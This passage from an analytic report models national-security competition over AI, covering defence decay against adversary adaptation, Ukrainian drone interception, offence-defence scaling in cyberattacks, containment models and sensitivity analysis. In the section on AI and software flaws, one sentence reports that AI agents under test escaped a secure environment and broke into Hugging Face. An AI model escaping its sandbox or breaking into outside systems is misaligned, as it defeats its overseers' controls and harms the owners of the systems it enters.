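Resilience lowers s, the chance that an attack succeeds. If s falls from 0.5 to 0.25, an attack is no longer worthwhile even if the rival is certain to gain a decisive lead, because 0.25 × 100 is less than 40. Countermeasures lower L for the state that has them, so it has less reason to attack its rival. If L falls to 50, an attack with s = 0.5 gains at most 25, which is also less than 40. Unlike MAIM, neither measure requires a state to judge correctly when its rival is about to succeed. Their weakness is the time they take, because a state that expects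 AGI within three years may not be able to disperse its data centres before then.

Mazarr's alternative resembles Rideout but relies more on diplomacy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, learn more about each other's progress, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make their societies more resilient. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which conflicts with the aim of knowing more about each other. The better each side hides its data centres, the less the other knows about its progress, and the more likely both are to form mistaken beliefs that make an attack look worthwhile.

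## Defensive investment and adversary adaptation

Dispersed data centres and new countermeasures protect a state only until its adversary finds a way round them. Because the adversary's learning erodes the protection that spending builds, a model should put spending and learning in the same feedback loop.

### Defence as a draining stock

Let D be the protection a state has in service, measured for example as the number of drone attacks it can stop each month. New spending adds I each month, and the adversary's learning removes a share δ of what remains:

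dD/dt = I − δ × D

This equation has the same form as the one for the army with 100 drones, with adversary learning in place of crashes and wear. Protection settles at I/δ. If each month's spending adds enough protection to stop 100 more attacks, and the adversary cancels 10 per cent of existing protection each month, the state ends up able to stop 1,000 attacks. If the adversary learns twice as fast, that falls to 500, and the state has to spend twice as much to get back to 1,000. The countermeasure half-life, h, is 0.69/δ, or about seven months when the adversary cancels 10 per cent a month.

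A constant δ probably overstates the effectiveness of large defences, because the adversary works hardest on whatever stops most of its attacks. If δ rises in proportion to D, protection grows only with the square root of spending, so doubling protection requires four times the spending.

### Defences that arrive late

A defence can lose value before it enters service if the adversary keeps changing its weapons in the meantime. If these changes halve the defence's value every h months, a defence that takes p months to field enters service with 2^(−p/h) of its original value.

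| Fielding time (p) | h = 3 months | h = 6 months | h = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 71% | 84% | 92% |
| 3 months | 50% | 71% | 84% |
| 6 months | 25% | 50% | 71% |
| 12 months | 6% | 25% | 50% |

When the adversary adapts faster, the defence is weaker on arrival and wears out sooner. If fielding takes six months and h falls from six months to three, the state must spend four times as much for the same protection.

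The formula doesn't apply if the adversary starts adapting only when it meets the defence. A jammer kept secret until its first use has its full value then and loses it afterwards. A modeller therefore has to decide whether the adversary's weapons change regardless of the defence or only in response to it.

A state can start building a defence earlier if it sees the threat coming. When its own laboratories reach a dangerous capability first, its margin is the diffusion lag (the time adversaries take to catch up) minus the time needed to field the defence. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, so a defence that takes four months to field would be ready three months early. Groups that rely on open-weight models lag by about three months, so against them the same defence would be about a month late.

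For AI-assisted cyberattacks, the length of the lag is uncertain. The Center for Strategic and International Studies writes in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026) that, by most assessments, China either already has models as capable as the new American ones or will have them in slightly less than a year. A US defence that takes six months to field could therefore be ready almost six months before China has such models or six months after.

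### Drones over Ukraine

Some of the few dated figures on both p and h come from the war in Ukraine. In April 2024 the Ukrainian state technology cluster Brave1 launched a competition for interceptor drones that could hit targets flying at up to 150 km/h. Defence24's *Race for the skies* puts the cost of an interceptor at $1,000 to $2,000, far less than the cost of the drones it destroys. The interceptors' main target was the Shahed, a propeller-driven attack drone of Iranian design that flies at less than 200 km/h. Ukraine eventually stopped about 90 per cent of the Shaheds.

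Russia then switched to jet engines. Outlook India's *Russia's Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine's Air-Defence Gap*, which draws on Reuters, reports that Russia launched about 450 drones flying at 240 to 500 km/h in June 2026 and about 2,850 in August. Ukraine tested new interceptors in early July, but several became hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 km/h, and others crashed.

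*Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks* (Mukhina, 2026) reported in early October that jet drones were getting past nearly half of Ukraine's air defences. According to *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026), Ukraine had raised its interception rate against jet drones from 50–60 per cent at the start of the summer to 77.4 per cent by December.

These figures allow a rough estimate of h. Russia launched more than 41,500 Shahed-type drones in the first seven months of 2026, about 5,900 a month. If launches stayed at that level, the share that were jets rose from 8 per cent in June to 48 per cent in August. If Ukraine stopped 90 per cent of the propeller drones and 55 per cent of the jets, its overall interception rate fell from 87 to 73 per cent in those two months, a half-life of about eight months. The number of drones getting through would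 have doubled, from about 750 a month to 1,600.

The estimate combines figures from different sources and ignores the time Russia spent developing the jets. The decline also couldn't have continued at that rate, because the interception rate would have stopped falling at 55 per cent once every drone had a jet engine, whereas in the formula it keeps halving. Ukraine later recovered, and it took two to six months to halve the share of jet drones that got through, depending on whether one counts from October or from the start of summer. A model that covers only a year or two of such a war should therefore let protection drop each time a new weapon appears and recover as the defender learns. The smooth curve is better suited to averages over many such cycles.

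The interception rate also doesn't show what protection costs. Vivdych (2026) points out in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* that the jet drones threaten the cheap interceptors that make Ukraine's missile defences affordable, but don't defeat the missile defences themselves. A state could keep *D* constant by firing more missiles and still be losing, because *I* would have to rise.

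Jamming follows a similar cycle. Jammers drown out the radio signals that a drone needs to navigate or receive its operator's commands. The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* describes a Ukrainian unit that exploits drones programmed to turn back when they lose their signal. The unit switches its jammer on and off, and the drone circles until it runs out of fuel. Reprogramming the drones is the obvious countermeasure. The analyst Thomas Withington told the newspaper that any advantage is temporary.

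Yaroslav Filimonov, the head of the Ukrainian jammer maker Kvertus, wrote in Novyny.LIVE's *Hunting drones* that older jammers were losing their effect as Russia changed frequencies and radio protocols. His company sells newer jammers, so he has a commercial interest in this claim, and he gives no rate from which to calculate h. He also expects drones that find their own targets to make units rely on other kinds of sensors, since a drone without an operator has no control link to detect. Such drones were not yet mass-produced by the end of 2025. If they go into mass production, AI would remove the control link that much of today's jamming targets, and the protection from jammers would drop in one step.

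### When both sides spend more

If attacker and defender both double their efforts, the outcome can change even though the ratio between them doesn't. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) defines the offence-defence balance as the relative effectiveness of spending on attack and defence, and examines how it changes as both sides spend more.

One of their models concerns zero days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker can find A of them and the defender D, and each finds flaws at random. The defender repairs what it finds, so the attacker is left on average with

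A × (N − D)/N

flaws to exploit, as long as neither A nor D exceeds N. With ten flaws and equal effort, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws, attackers benefit at first because the two sides rarely find the same ones. Defenders benefit later, once they find all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

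Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a ground invasion. Suppose a border has ten points, each with room for one unit of troops from each side. An attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through at a point. The defender spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates them. If both sides have three units, the attacker can put one unit at each of three points, and 1.2 units survive the breakthrough. If both have five, no attackers get through. They suggest France might have fared better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources, because cost was probably one reason its fortified Maginot Line didn't extend along the Belgian border.

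The defender's later advantage depends on saturation, meaning that the defender can cover every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence can achieve this, since interceptors sometimes miss and get in each other's way. If one interceptor is fired at each missile and hits 80 per cent of the time, on average two of 10 missiles get through, and 20 of 100. Scaling up then always helps the attacker. They consider saturation more plausible, though far from certain, against drone swarms, because defending drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn.

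So far, the war in Ukraine looks more like the missile case. Russia launched about 2,800 Shaheds in 2023, or 230 a month, and 5,900 a month in 2026. Even if Ukraine had stopped 90 per cent of them in both years, the number getting through would have risen from 23 a month to 590.

### AI and software flaws

AI that finds flaws faster raises both A and D, so whether it helps attackers depends partly on how many flaws remain, which nobody knows. AI tools may find the same flaws more often than people do, which would favour the defender because a flaw that both sides find is no longer a zero day. Defenders may also one day find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula assumes that no new flaws appear, but every software update can add some. In a longer simulation, N should therefore be a stock with an inflow.

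CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) notes that AI has traditionally helped defenders by letting them monitor more systems and respond at once. It warns that the newest models could help attackers more, partly because running them is increasingly expensive. A defender who has to check an entire network would pay that cost far more often than an attacker who needs only one way in.

The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts short-term gains for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders, the same sequence as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. It was written soon after AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 escaped a supposedly secure environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is strong evidence that AI can attack real systems, but not that it is more useful for attack than for defense, because defenders can use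 the same skill to find and fix flaws.

The competing assessments also use different measures. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several, including the damage attacks do, what each side spends and how difficult attacking is. It concludes that a single verdict isn't very useful because the goal is to help defenders whichever side has the advantage. A modeller still has to pick a measure, and it should match the question. For example, a ministry worried about blackouts needs to know the expected damage rather than the number of flaws.

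Many defenders also won't keep up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters only if organisations invest in defence. In the table's example, hospital staff find two of ten flaws. An attacker who also finds two can then exploit 1.6 on average, while one who finds all ten with AI's help can exploit eight. A national model should therefore have at least two stocks of defence, one for organisations that adopt AI quickly and one for those that don't.

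Spending on defence can even speed up the adversary's learning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI developed for defence may also accelerate offensive capabilities, in sometimes unpredictable ways. I would represent this by raising δ in the draining-stock equation. If a programme doubles both defensive investment and δ, protection stays where it was.

The relative speed of attack and detection may matter more than the number of attacks. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an attacker who has to get through several layers of defence before being detected. In a simple version with ten layers, if detection is as fast as the attacker, the attacker has an even chance of passing each layer and about one chance in 1,000 of passing all ten. If detection becomes half as fast, the chance per layer rises to two in three and the overall chance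 to one in 58. This is as bad for the defender as facing 18 times as many attacks, but about seven more layers would make up for it.

Defenders can also slow attackers down, for instance by requiring human approval for risky actions or locking accounts after suspicious behaviour. Attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms, so AI may not speed up their attacks as much as it otherwise could.

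Fielding time includes the time users take to install a repair as well as the time it takes to find the flaw. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 for the flaws that the WannaCry ransomware exploited worldwide that May, but a warning time of two months was too short for the victims. *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (Jalali, 2017) uses the case to illustrate how poorly many organisations manage known risks.

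### Managers who wait

Jalali built a system dynamics game to test whether experienced managers invest in cyber defence early enough. Players spend five simulated years running a company that starts with 100 computer systems and no defences. Each year they choose how much of the IT budget to spend on preventing, detecting and recovering from attacks, up to 5 per cent for each. Five attacks occur during the game. Spending reduces profit immediately, but protection takes time to build up. Attacks cost much more once systems are vulnerable. If four of the 100 systems are compromised, for example, profit falls by 20 per cent.

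The players were 38 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience and 29 master's students with none. In 1,479 complete runs, players who invested early earned less at first and more once the attacks began. The professionals' best scores weren't significantly different from the students', whether the attacks came at fixed or random times. With groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate difference, so the result shows only that experience gave no large advantage.

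Jalali also reports that professionals learned to invest early by playing repeatedly, based on the finding that those who played more rounds had higher best scores. This evidence is weaker because someone who makes more attempts tends to get a higher best score even without learning anything. The link between rounds played and best score was also slightly stronger among the students, although it was statistically significant only among the professionals.

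The game's attackers don't adapt to the player's defences, and those defences never lose their effect, so a player can invest early and then stop. If countermeasures had a half-life of one year, an initial investment would retain only 6 per cent of its effect after four years. Managers who had learned to invest early might then also need to learn to keep investing. Governments face the same temptation to cut defences after quiet years, but Jalali's players were company staff and students, so the size of the effect in a defence ministry is unknown.

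### Containment and runaway

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model the attacker's capability as a stock too. They work for the US Federal Reserve and are mainly concerned with banks that depend on the same AI models. They distinguish detection, which has to keep up with the attacker, from prevention, which removes an opportunity for attack, for instance by revoking a password or deleting a dangerous tool.

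In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, which discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year, detection costs 5 units in total if the attacker never improves, 8 if the attacker improves by 3.75 per cent a year, and 50 at 9 per cent. At 10 per cent or more, no finite budget is enough. Deleting an opportunity costs 2 units, however fast the attacker improves. Nagaraj and Lee caution that detection and deletion aren't substitutes, because detection limits repairable damage, while deletion rules out irreparable damage.

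The claim that no budget is enough also depends on adding up costs forever. Over five years, detecting an attacker whose capability grows at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year would cost just under 8 units, the same as the budget in the example.

Many opportunities can't be deleted, only made harder to exploit. For these, Nagaraj and Lee use two linked equations. With some letters changed, A for the attacker's capability and B for the barriers the defender has built, they are

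dA/dt = A × (g × e^(−B) − w)

dB/dt = u − v × A

The attacker's capability grows at rate g and decays at rate w. Barriers slow the growth because they leave the attacker less to gain. The defender adds barriers at rate u, and each unit of the attacker's capability opens new ways round them at rate v. The illustrative values are g = 0.5, w = 0.1, u = 0.3 and v = 0.5.

Both quantities stay constant if A is u/v, or 0.6, and B is 1.61, but a small departure from these values usually grows. Either barriers accumulate and the attacker's capability fades, which Nagaraj and Lee call containment, or the attacker opens ways round the barriers faster than the defender can build them, which they call runaway. Solving the equations for the boundary between these outcomes gives the strongest attacker that a given level of barriers can contain.

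| Barriers at the start (B) | Strongest attacker contained (A) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 1.61 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1.08 |

Nagaraj and Lee emphasise the ratio u/v, but containment also depends on the starting levels of the attacker and the barriers. An attacker that starts at 0.5 is below that ratio but still escapes containment if barriers start at 1. If the attacker's growth rate g doubles to 1, the strongest attacker that barriers of 1 can contain falls from 0.39 to 0.19. Faster AI progress could therefore let a contained threat escape even if the defender's behaviour stays the same.

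All these numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee say that measuring the attacker's growth rate is the main unsolved problem.

### From banks to states

The distinction between detection and prevention applies well to national security. A government can prevent some attacks by disconnecting a dam's controls from the internet once, but it has to keep updating the software that detects intruders. The finding that connected institutions underinvest in prevention, because each bears only part of the losses its own weakness causes, also applies to allies that share networks. A minimum security standard for all of them would address this problem.

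The containment result transfers less well because it relies on barriers discouraging the attacker. This is plausible for criminals, who may give up if there is little to steal. A rival state builds cyber forces for many purposes and against many countries, so one victim's barriers would hardly slow it. If barriers don't affect the attacker's growth at all, its capability grows at a continuous rate of 40 per cent a year in the illustration. An attacker that starts at 0.1 passes 0.6 after four and a half years, and from then on the barriers shrink. No starting level of barriers contains such an attacker, so the defender has to keep building barriers at a faster rate, perhaps with its own AI.

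The defender in the equations also has no weapons, whereas most states both attack and defend. If a state builds a cyber unit that it regards as protection, its rival may expand its own, which is the kind of reaction Richardson's equations describe. A model of two states would need four stocks, one for attack and one for defence on each side, and separate parameters for how strongly each state reacts to its rival's attack forces and to its rival's defences. Nagaraj and Lee's equations include two of the links but none of the reactions between rivals.

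### Attacks on military AI

AI that protects a state can become a target. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the British foreign ministry, examines how attacks that disrupt, deny or manipulate AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure could affect escalation, trust, the credibility of a state's threats and the ability to tell who was responsible. Most research on military AI and strategic stability has instead considered systems that work as intended.

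In a model, such attacks can reduce a stock or change a parameter. In the false-alarm illustration, AI that doubled the speed of checking kept mistaken responses at 0.10 a year when leaders had five minutes to decide. If an adversary disabled the AI, the rate would return to 0.45. The attacker would then face an opponent more likely to respond by mistake, which is a reason for both sides to leave warning systems alone.

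Relying on the same AI model creates a different risk. Suppose ten units each use a different AI model and an adversary has an independent 10 per cent chance of disabling each one. On average one unit loses its AI, and the chance of all ten losing theirs is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, the average loss is the same but the chance of all ten losing their AI is 10 per cent. A system dynamics model that tracks only the average would not capture this difference, so the modeller should simulate such failures as random events, as with accidents in a crisis.

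Adversarial attacks may be less dangerous than laboratory studies suggest. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examined attacks meant to hide objects from the US military's AI and found many of them impractical, because they require detailed knowledge of the system and access that an enemy would rarely have. The study covered only this kind of attack and predates today's AI agents, which may have reduced the knowledge an attacker needs. Making a system more robust also often reduces its performance, according to the European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI enabled military systems*, so a model that adds robustness should lower fielded capability.

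### Resilience instead of speed

Some protection doesn't depend on predicting the adversary's next method. Spare transformers, for example, help restore power after a cyberattack, a drone strike or a storm. Such measures reduce the damage from successful attacks but don't prevent attacks. They have a low δ in the draining-stock equation, though an adversary can still target the spares.

Jackson (2026), in the RAND essay *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience can also decide who gains most from AI. Accidents, misuse and disruption consume part of the benefits, so the country that first develops advanced AI may not accumulate the largest net benefit over time. In Jackson's notional example, a runner-up whose costs are 5 per cent lower eventually overtakes the leader.

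As an illustration, suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the runner-up starts three years late. If AI-related damage to the leader is 90 a year, the leader gains 10 a year and the runner-up 14.5, so the runner-up closes its initial gap of 30 in less than seven years. If the damage to the leader is 102, the leader loses 2 a year while the runner-up gains 3.1. If it is only 20, the runner-up gains 81 a year against the leader's 80 and needs 240 years to catch up.

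Jackson's argument is therefore strong only if the harm from AI is nearly as large as the benefit, or larger. He acknowledges that resilience matters less when the harm is small. His example also favours the runner-up by assuming that resilience takes no resources and that the leader doesn't use its head start against its rival. In a military competition, a three-year lead could let a state disable the rival's AI programme or force concessions before the marathon has properly begun. A state that gives up speed for resilience therefore has to be able to protect itself while it is behind.

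## Which parameters drive the results

The equations for arms, capability, decisions, crises and defences contain more than a dozen parameters, and no ministry can measure or influence all of them. Sensitivity analysis helps to pick which ones to work on by dividing the variation in a model's result among the inputs that cause it. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from uncertainty analysis, which measures how widely the result could vary.

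### Changing one parameter at a time

The simplest method is to change one parameter, hold the others fixed and see how far the result moves. The elasticity is the percentage change in the result caused by a 1 per cent change in the parameter. The arms of two identical states settle at g/(a − k), where g is grievance, a is restraint and k is reactivity. Differentiating this level with respect to each parameter, then multiplying by the parameter and dividing by the level, gives the elasticities:

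- reactivity: k/(a − k)
- restraint: −a/(a − k)
- grievance: 1

At a = 0.25 and k = 0.20 they are 4, −5 and 1. They add up to zero because raising all three parameters by the same percentage speeds everything up but doesn't change the resting level.

An elasticity is accurate only for small changes. With g = 5, each state settles at 100 units. If g rises by 10 per cent, the level rises to 110, as expected. If k rises by 10 per cent, an elasticity of 4 would give a level of 140. The level actually rises to 167, because the elasticity grows as k approaches a.

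| Reactivity (k) | Resting level | Elasticity for k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 33 | 0.7 |
| 0.15 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 4 |
| 0.24 | 500 | 24 |
| 0.249 | 5,000 | 249 |

At k = 0.25, arms never settle at a fixed level, so an analyst who estimates k at 0.24, plus or minus 5 per cent, can't tell whether arms will settle at 227 units or grow forever.

Arms take decades to reach these levels, so the sensitivities also depend on how long the model runs. The next table shows how much a 10 per cent increase in each quantity changes a state's arms if both states start at 50 units.

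| Quantity raised by 10% | After 5 years | After 20 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactivity (k) | +9% | +26% | +67% |
| Restraint (a) | −10% | −23% | −33% |
| Grievance (g) | +4% | +8% | +10% |
| Starting arms | +6% | +2% | 0% |

The arms the states start with matter more than grievance and nearly as much as reactivity over five years, but hardly matter after twenty.

### What this method misses

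Suppose a modeller starts from a = 0.25 and k = 0.20 but thinks k could be 0.23 and a could be 0.225. If only k rises, arms settle at 250 units, and if only a falls, they settle at 200. If both change, k exceeds a and arms grow without limit. A modeller who changes one parameter at a time would miss that combination and report no risk of a runaway race.

When modellers change one parameter at a time, the share of combinations they leave untested grows quickly with the number of parameters. Saltelli and colleagues picture the possible values as a cube with the modeller's best guess at its centre. All of these tests fall within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. With three parameters the sphere fills about half of the cube, but with ten it fills only 0.25 per cent. Wilmes's model of a race in autonomous weapons has 66 parameters.

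In the highly cited papers that Saltelli and colleagues reviewed, 42 per cent of the sensitivity analyses used this method. It is adequate for linear models, in which a parameter has the same effect whatever the values of the others, but only 7 per cent of the papers had a clearly linear model. The reviewers suggest that the method is popular because its results are easy to interpret, the model is less likely to crash, and a full analysis may produce an inconveniently wide range of outcomes.

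### Dividing the variance

Global methods vary all the parameters together, as Wilmes did with Latin Hypercube sampling. An analyst can then use Sobol indices to divide the variance of the results (a measure of their spread) among the parameters. A parameter's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned its true value. Its total index also includes the share it causes in combination with other parameters.

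In the example with two values of k and two of a, if the four combinations are equally likely, one in four produces a runaway race, and the variance of that yes-or-no outcome is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If k is known to be 0.20, a runaway race is impossible and the variance is zero. If k is known to be 0.23, the chance is one half and the variance is 0.25. The average of these two variances is 0.125, a third less than 0.1875, so the first-order index of k is one third. The index of a is also one third. The remaining third of the variance comes from the two parameters in combination, so each has a total index of two thirds. Changing one parameter at a time would have given both a score of zero.

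Jadun, Vimmerstedt and colleagues (2017), in *Application of a variance-based sensitivity analysis method*, calculated sensitivity indices for a system dynamics model of three competing biofuel technologies, whose costs fall as producers gain experience. The first-order indices of the model's nine parameters add up to 0.667, so about a third of the variance came from interactions. Technology C's learning rate in its commercial stage had a first-order index of only 0.013 but a total index of 0.140. It mattered mainly when technology B's learning rate was also high, because B and C together could keep technology A from dominating the market.

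The drawback is that this design needs many runs. Jadun and colleagues needed 40,000 for nine parameters. Wilmes's 66 parameters would need 268,000, about 54 times as many as she ran.

### The chosen range can decide the ranking

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the method to AI research. It models a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating even though the numbers of chips and researchers stay fixed. This corresponds to φ above 1 in the growth equation for frontier capability.

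In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires two ratios to be above 1. The first is growth in efficiency (the research AI can do with a given amount of computing power) divided by growth in research staff, with a best estimate of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The second is growth in the range of research tasks AI can do divided by the same staff growth, with a best estimate of 3.45. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of 200,000 random draws, but Tadepalli cautions that this share is not a probability. Efficiency growth had the most influence on the results, with a first-order index of 0.45, compared with 0.11 for staff growth and 0.02 or less for each of the other four inputs.

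Efficiency growth ranks first because the paper samples it from a wider range, not because it has a stronger effect in the equations. A 1 per cent change in either growth rate moves the first ratio by about 1 per cent. But efficiency growth ranges from 0.42 to 2.02, almost a fivefold difference, while staff growth ranges from 0.64 to 1.15, less than a twofold difference. If the published estimates of efficiency growth agreed as closely as those of staff growth, staff growth would probably rank first, because it also enters the second ratio.

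The same thing can happen in a simple model of who leads in military AI. The leader's advantage, in months, is the rival's laboratory lag plus the rival's adoption lag minus the leader's adoption lag, so a one-month change in any of the three changes the advantage by one month. Suppose the rival's laboratory lag is between 4 and 14 months and the leader's adoption lag is between 18 and 30. The table gives the Sobol indices for two assumptions about the rival's adoption lag, both with a midpoint of 12 months.

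| Parameter | Rival's adoption lag 9–15 months | Rival's adoption lag 3–21 months |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory lag | 36% | 18% |
| Leader's adoption lag | 51% | 25% |
| Rival's adoption lag | 13% | 57% |

The rival's adoption lag moves from last place to first because the modeller stated more uncertainty about its value. The shape of the distribution within a range can also affect the ranking. Paleari and Confalonieri (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis of a sensitivity analysis*, varied the assumed distributions in a model of rice growth, and the two most important parameters swapped places in 22 per cent of cases.

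A high Sobol index therefore means that measuring the parameter better would reduce the uncertainty of the result most. The elasticity is a better guide than the Sobol index to which parameter a government would gain most by trying to change, provided the modeller checks it at more than one starting point.

### A model of slowing AI down

In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built a system dynamics model of how regulation could slow or pause AI development. The bottom layer of the model contains the technical and market forces behind AI progress. These forces produce present harms and fears of future ones, which form the middle layer. In the top layer, public concern, activism and industry lobbying shape regulation, which in turn affects AI progress.

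Four loops produce most of the model's behavior. AI capability speeds its own growth. Safety research also benefits from better AI but competes with capability development. Harms raise public grievance, which leads to regulation. Activists speed up that response, and companies with an interest in AI slow it down. The team scaled every quantity from 0 to 1, with a capability of 1 meaning AGI. They revised the logic whenever a run gave an implausible result, so the plausibility of the final runs is weak evidence for the model.

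The team concluded that every step between an AI advance and a new rule loses strength and takes time, so transparency laws that look weak could matter a lot by shortening the government's response. It also listed the speed of response to incidents among the factors with the most leverage. However, it lacked the time and suitable tools to run a sensitivity analysis, so nobody has tested that ranking.

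A second, much smaller model gave a clearer result. It has one stock for capability, C, and one for the limits on it, R. These two equations reproduce the behaviour the team describes:

dC/dt = f × (C − R)

dR/dt = r × (C − R)

Here f is how fast capability accelerates and r is how strongly regulators respond to the gap between capability and limits. The gap grows at the rate f − r, so the ratio r/f determines the shape of the curve. The table uses illustrative values of f = 0.5, a starting capability of 1 and no initial limits.

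| Year | r/f = 0.8 | r/f = 1 | r/f = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 33 | 11 | 5.3 |
| 30 | 96 | 16 | 5.8 |

Capability grows exponentially when the ratio is below 1, grows linearly when it is exactly 1, and levels off when it is above 1. The team found that the other parameters affect only the scale. In the illustration, doubling the starting capability doubles every number in the table, and doubling both rates makes everything happen twice as fast.

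A government may still care about the scale. Capability levels off at 6 times its starting value when the ratio is 1.2, and at 21 times when the ratio is 1.05. If AI became dangerous at 10 times its starting capability, the policy with a ratio of 1.05 would fail even though capability eventually levels off.

The result also depends on regulators responding immediately. If they respond to the gap as it was some years earlier, a ratio above 1 is no longer enough to close it. With f = 0.5 and r = 0.6, the gap closes only if the delay is shorter than about 1.8 years. With a longer delay, capability and limits overshoot each other by growing amounts, much as Faria and Martynyuk found for arms races with delays. This qualification matters because the team's own larger model has many delays.

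### Speeds and starting levels

Comparisons of this kind recur throughout the models of AI and national security.

| Factor | Comparison | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Arms build-up | Reactivity against restraint (k/a) | Above 1, arms grow without limit |
| AI research | Growth in AI's research output against growth in staff | Above 1 on both of Tadepalli's measures, progress keeps accelerating |
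| Regulation | Regulators' response against capability acceleration (r/f) | Above 1, capability levels off if the response is prompt |
| Diffusion | Diffusion lag against fielding time (1/d and p) | If the lag is longer, the defence is ready before the threat |
| Decision speed | Decision time multiplied by checking rate | Each additional unit cuts mistaken responses by 63% |
| Escalation | Severity of a reply against the act it answers (m) | Above 1, the crisis grows |
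| Defence and adaptation | Fielding time against countermeasure half-life (p/h) | Each additional unit halves a defence's value on arrival |

All of these except the escalation factor compare speeds or times. None contains a starting level, which suggests that how fast each side moves matters more than how much it has at the start. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) reaches a similar result for cyber attack and defence. In its model, attacker and defender both invest in AI, and the attacker's investment also makes the defender's less effective. If the model has only one equilibrium, the two sides reach it however much each invests at first.

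This is partly a consequence of the equations that modellers choose. In a linear model with a stable resting level, the influence of the starting point always fades. In other models it can last:

- **Two contented states.** In Richardson's equations with k above a, a difference of two units in starting arms decided whether two such states disarmed or raced.
- **Containment of an attacker.** In Nagaraj and Lee's model, barriers that contain a weak attacker can fail against a stronger one, although every rate is the same.
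- **Learning by doing.** In the biofuel model, early investment brings experience, which lowers costs and attracts more investment, so a head start can help one technology take over the market.
- **Fragile defences.** Bono's model can have more than one equilibrium if the attacker's investment erodes defences exponentially, and the starting point can then determine which one the two sides reach.

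In models of growth at the frontier, a single parameter, φ, can determine whether an early lead shrinks or grows. Suppose one state starts with AI 10 per cent more capable than its rival's, and both follow the growth equation with g = 0.5. After three and a half years, the lead has shrunk to 5 per cent if φ is 0.5 and is still 10 per cent if φ is 1. If φ is 1.5, the leader's AI is 2.5 times as capable as the rival's. Starting levels therefore matter most when AI improves itself ever faster, which is the scenario that worries people most.

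They also matter when an irreversible event can end the run early. In the crisis example without talks, if the first act had severity 8 instead of 10, tension would stay below about 31 and never reach the threshold of 35.

### Rankings for four outcomes

A parameter can dominate one outcome and have no effect on another. The table ranks parameters by elasticity for three outcomes. For the question of who leads, it instead shows how many months a 10 per cent increase in a parameter would add to the leader's advantage. All the values are illustrative, and those in brackets follow from assumptions explained below.

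| Outcome | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run arms level | Restraint (−5) | Reactivity (4) | Grievance (1) | Starting arms (0) |
| Who leads in fielded AI | Leader's adoption lag (−2.4 months) | Rival's adoption lag (1.2 months) | Laboratory lag (0.7 months) | Speed of the frontier (0) |
| Chance of war | Escalation factor (10) | Decision time (−3) | Checking rate (−1.8) | False alarms per year (1) |
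| Protection against attack | Countermeasure half-life (1.7) | Spending (1) | Fielding time (−0.7) | Starting protection (0) |

The level at which arms settle is equally elastic to a state's reactivity and to bias in its estimate of its rival, because the two are multiplied together. A reaction delay doesn't change that level, so its elasticity is zero.

**Who leads.** The row assumes lags of 24 months for the leader's armed forces, 12 for the rival's and 7 in the laboratory. The leader's adoption lag ranks first because it is the longest. If the frontier advances steadily, its speed affects the size of the gap but not who is ahead. In *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*, the hegemon won races only when it bought systems faster than its rival, which also suggests that adoption matters more than invention.

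**Chance of war.** Here a false alarm that staff fail to recognise starts a crisis of ten replies, and the chance of war is proportional to the severity of the last reply. Leaders have ten minutes to decide, but useful data take four minutes to arrive. A 10 per cent rise in m multiplies the chance of war by 2.6, while a 10 per cent longer decision time cuts it by 26 per cent. With only two replies, the elasticity of m would fall from 10 to 2 and decision time would become the most influential parameter. Decision time matters more than checking speed because faster analysis can't shorten the wait for data.

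**Protection against attack.** With monthly spending I, the protection in service in the long run is

I × 2^(−p/h) × h/0.69

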